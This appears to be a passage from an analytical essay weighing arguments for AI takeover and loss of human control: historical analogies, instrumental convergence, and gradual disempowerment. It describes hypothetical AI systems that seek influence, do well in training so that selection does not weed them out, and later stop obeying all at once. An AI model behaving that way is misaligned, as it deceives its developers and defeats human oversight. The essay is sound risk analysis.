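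One way to judge whether a new line of evidence adds anything is to ask which rival explanation it could rule out. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* develops this idea using the example of the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 noticed tiny particles of pollen moving about in water. To check whether the motion was peculiar to that plant, he tried pollen from other species, which also moved. He then tried powdered minerals, and they moved too, so the cause couldn't be a life force in the pollen. The experiments had much in common, including the water, and many of the same faults could have spoiled them all, but each was still valuable because it eliminated a rival explanation.

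Takeover analogies and instrumental convergence might agree only because people picture AI as a single person with a plan. The gorillas and mammoths are some evidence against this, because hunters and loggers displaced them without a common plan. The conquistadors are weaker evidence, because each expedition had a commander who wanted to rule. Someone who already accepts instrumental convergence should therefore learn more from the species comparison than from the conquest comparison.

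### Examples chosen to fit the theory

An analogy can also depend on a theory because someone chose it to illustrate that theory. The 2026 catalogue that lists Pizarro and Stuxnet among its precedents for takeover has a separate section on instrumental convergence, with four entries.

According to the first entry, on revolutions, the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, Fidel Castro's followers, the Iranian revolutionaries and the Chinese Communists wanted very different societies, but they all secured the army and the police, then took over newspapers, schools and courts. According to the second, on religion, the medieval Catholic Church fought kings over who could appoint bishops, because bishops controlled land, courts and taxes. Later the Jesuits, a Catholic order, became confessors and tutors to monarchs. The third entry is about bureaucracies, such as the US Department of Homeland Security, and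 the fourth is about cancer.

These cases are weak evidence for the theory because the writer was looking for cases that agreed with it. Suppose there have been 10,000 organisations with strong aims. The writer could have found four that sought power far beyond their original purpose whether 90 per cent of them did so or only 1 per cent, since even 1 per cent is 100 organisations. To tell these possibilities apart, somebody would have to pick organisations without knowing how they had behaved. Such a sample might include the Carthusians, monks who have lived mostly in silence and seclusion since the eleventh century, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares and closed soon after its own chairman helped to persuade Congress to deregulate the industry.

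Looking for examples of a theory can also affect how a writer describes them. Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security authority over immigration, transport security and disaster response at the start, by merging 22 existing agencies. According to the catalogue, however, the department began as an effort to coordinate counterterrorism and quickly accumulated that authority. The department may have sought more power since then, but those original responsibilities aren't evidence that it did.

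If an example adds only a story to the theory, either both are sound or neither is. In the arithmetic above, the chance that at least one is sound would then be 0.3, the same as for a single argument.

A defender of the catalogue could reply that the cases support the theory by showing that real, imperfectly united organisations seek power. Two leading Bolsheviks publicly opposed the seizure of power in 1917. For almost forty years from 1378, rival popes each claimed to lead the Catholic Church. Neither organisation was close to being a perfect maximiser with one fixed goal, but both sought power and gained a great deal of it. If a critic claims that only a perfectly coherent agent would seek power, a single counterexample refutes the claim, regardless of how it was found.

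This reply answers that critic well, but it doesn't establish that AI will have goals. Organisations consist of people, and people often want income, status and safety whatever their organisation is for. A church might therefore gain power because power helps to save souls, because bishops enjoy it, or both. Revolutionaries are an especially poor test, since taking power is close to their final goal. The cases may raise the probability that instrumental convergence is sound if AI has stable but imperfect goals, but they hardly affect the 0.5 probability that it will have such goals.

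Cancer is the only one of the analogies that doesn't involve human ambition. A tumour draws blood vessels towards itself and evades the immune system, but no cell reasons that this would be useful. Cells that divide quickly and escape destruction leave more copies, so they become more common. Cancer is therefore a poor illustration of instrumental convergence, which is about agents choosing means to their goals, but a better one of how something can take resources from a larger system without being an agent.

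### Losing control without a unified agent

Humans could lose control even if both arguments failed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen "without any coordinated power-seeking".

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to labour. Companies therefore have to make things people want, and governments need people to work and pay taxes. People also influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but much of that influence depends on others needing their work and money.

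Suppose AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on human staff lose business to companies that don't. As wages shrink, people buy less, and more of the economy goes into things like computing infrastructure. Governments that tax AI profits instead of wages have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies spend some of their profits lobbying against laws that would protect human jobs, which makes it harder for people to use politics to defend their place in the economy.

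Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich, perhaps through a basic income, but lose influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

None of these steps requires an AI with a goal of its own. Tools would be enough, as long as their owners had to keep using them to avoid losing to competitors. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a danger even if the species comparison, the conquest comparison and instrumental convergence all fail. It might not count as a takeover, because it could end with nobody, human or AI, in control. But if humans lost control permanently, it would still be an existential catastrophe.

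This danger also calls for different precautions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough, because the designers face the same competitive pressure as everyone else. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

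An earlier account, *What failure looks like* by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), has two parts. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, but not at pursuing the goals they care about. For example, a police force could use AI to reduce reported crimes by making it harder to complain, without preventing any crime. Companies, investors and legislators make similar mistakes. People correct the measures for a while, but the systems become too complicated for them to follow. Attempts at large reforms are eventually opposed by "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

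The second part adds AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that do well in training, and a system that sought influence would have good reason to do well, so training might not weed it out. Such systems could be useful for years. Then a war or cyberattack might cause so many to fail or stop obeying at once that people couldn't recover. Christiano thinks the reasoning behind this behaviour could take place inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. As with the tumour, selection can favour whatever expands its own influence, even if nobody intended to produce it.

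The systems in the first part of Christiano's account are more than tools. In a correction to an online summary of the debate over it, a reader stressed that these systems have agency and are not narrow. Christiano's account therefore needs goal-directed systems but not a single agent, while Kulveit and colleagues' account can do without both.

A shorter argument on AI Impacts' list of ten, "loss of control via inferiority", reaches a similar conclusion. The argument is that if AI makes better decisions than people, people will leave most decisions to it and so lose control of the future. One objection on the list is that people don't seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. This is true of a chess program, which its owner can ignore, but the objection is weaker for software whose recommendations a company must follow to stay in business.

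Critics object that the gradual accounts leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that their imagined society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He expects people to organise for and against AI, partly in response to what they think is coming, and the future to branch in ways that aren't visible in current trends.

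Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. Neither side can settle how strong the opposition would be, and it may well differ between countries. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about where human influence comes from, opposition will work better early on. A strike, for example, is a serious threat to a company only while it still needs its workers.

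An argument that doesn't depend on stable AI goals adds more than another one that does. Go back to the harshest version of the arithmetic, in which two arguments share a premise and the chance that at least one is sound is 0.42. A third argument with the same premise raises this to about 0.47. But suppose gradual disempowerment has a probability of 0.3 of being sound, whether or not AI has goals. The chance that at least one of the three arguments for a permanent loss of human control is sound then rises to

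1 − 0.58 × 0.7 ≈ 0.59.

If people later learned that AI would never have stable goals of its own, the figure would fall to 0.3, not to zero.
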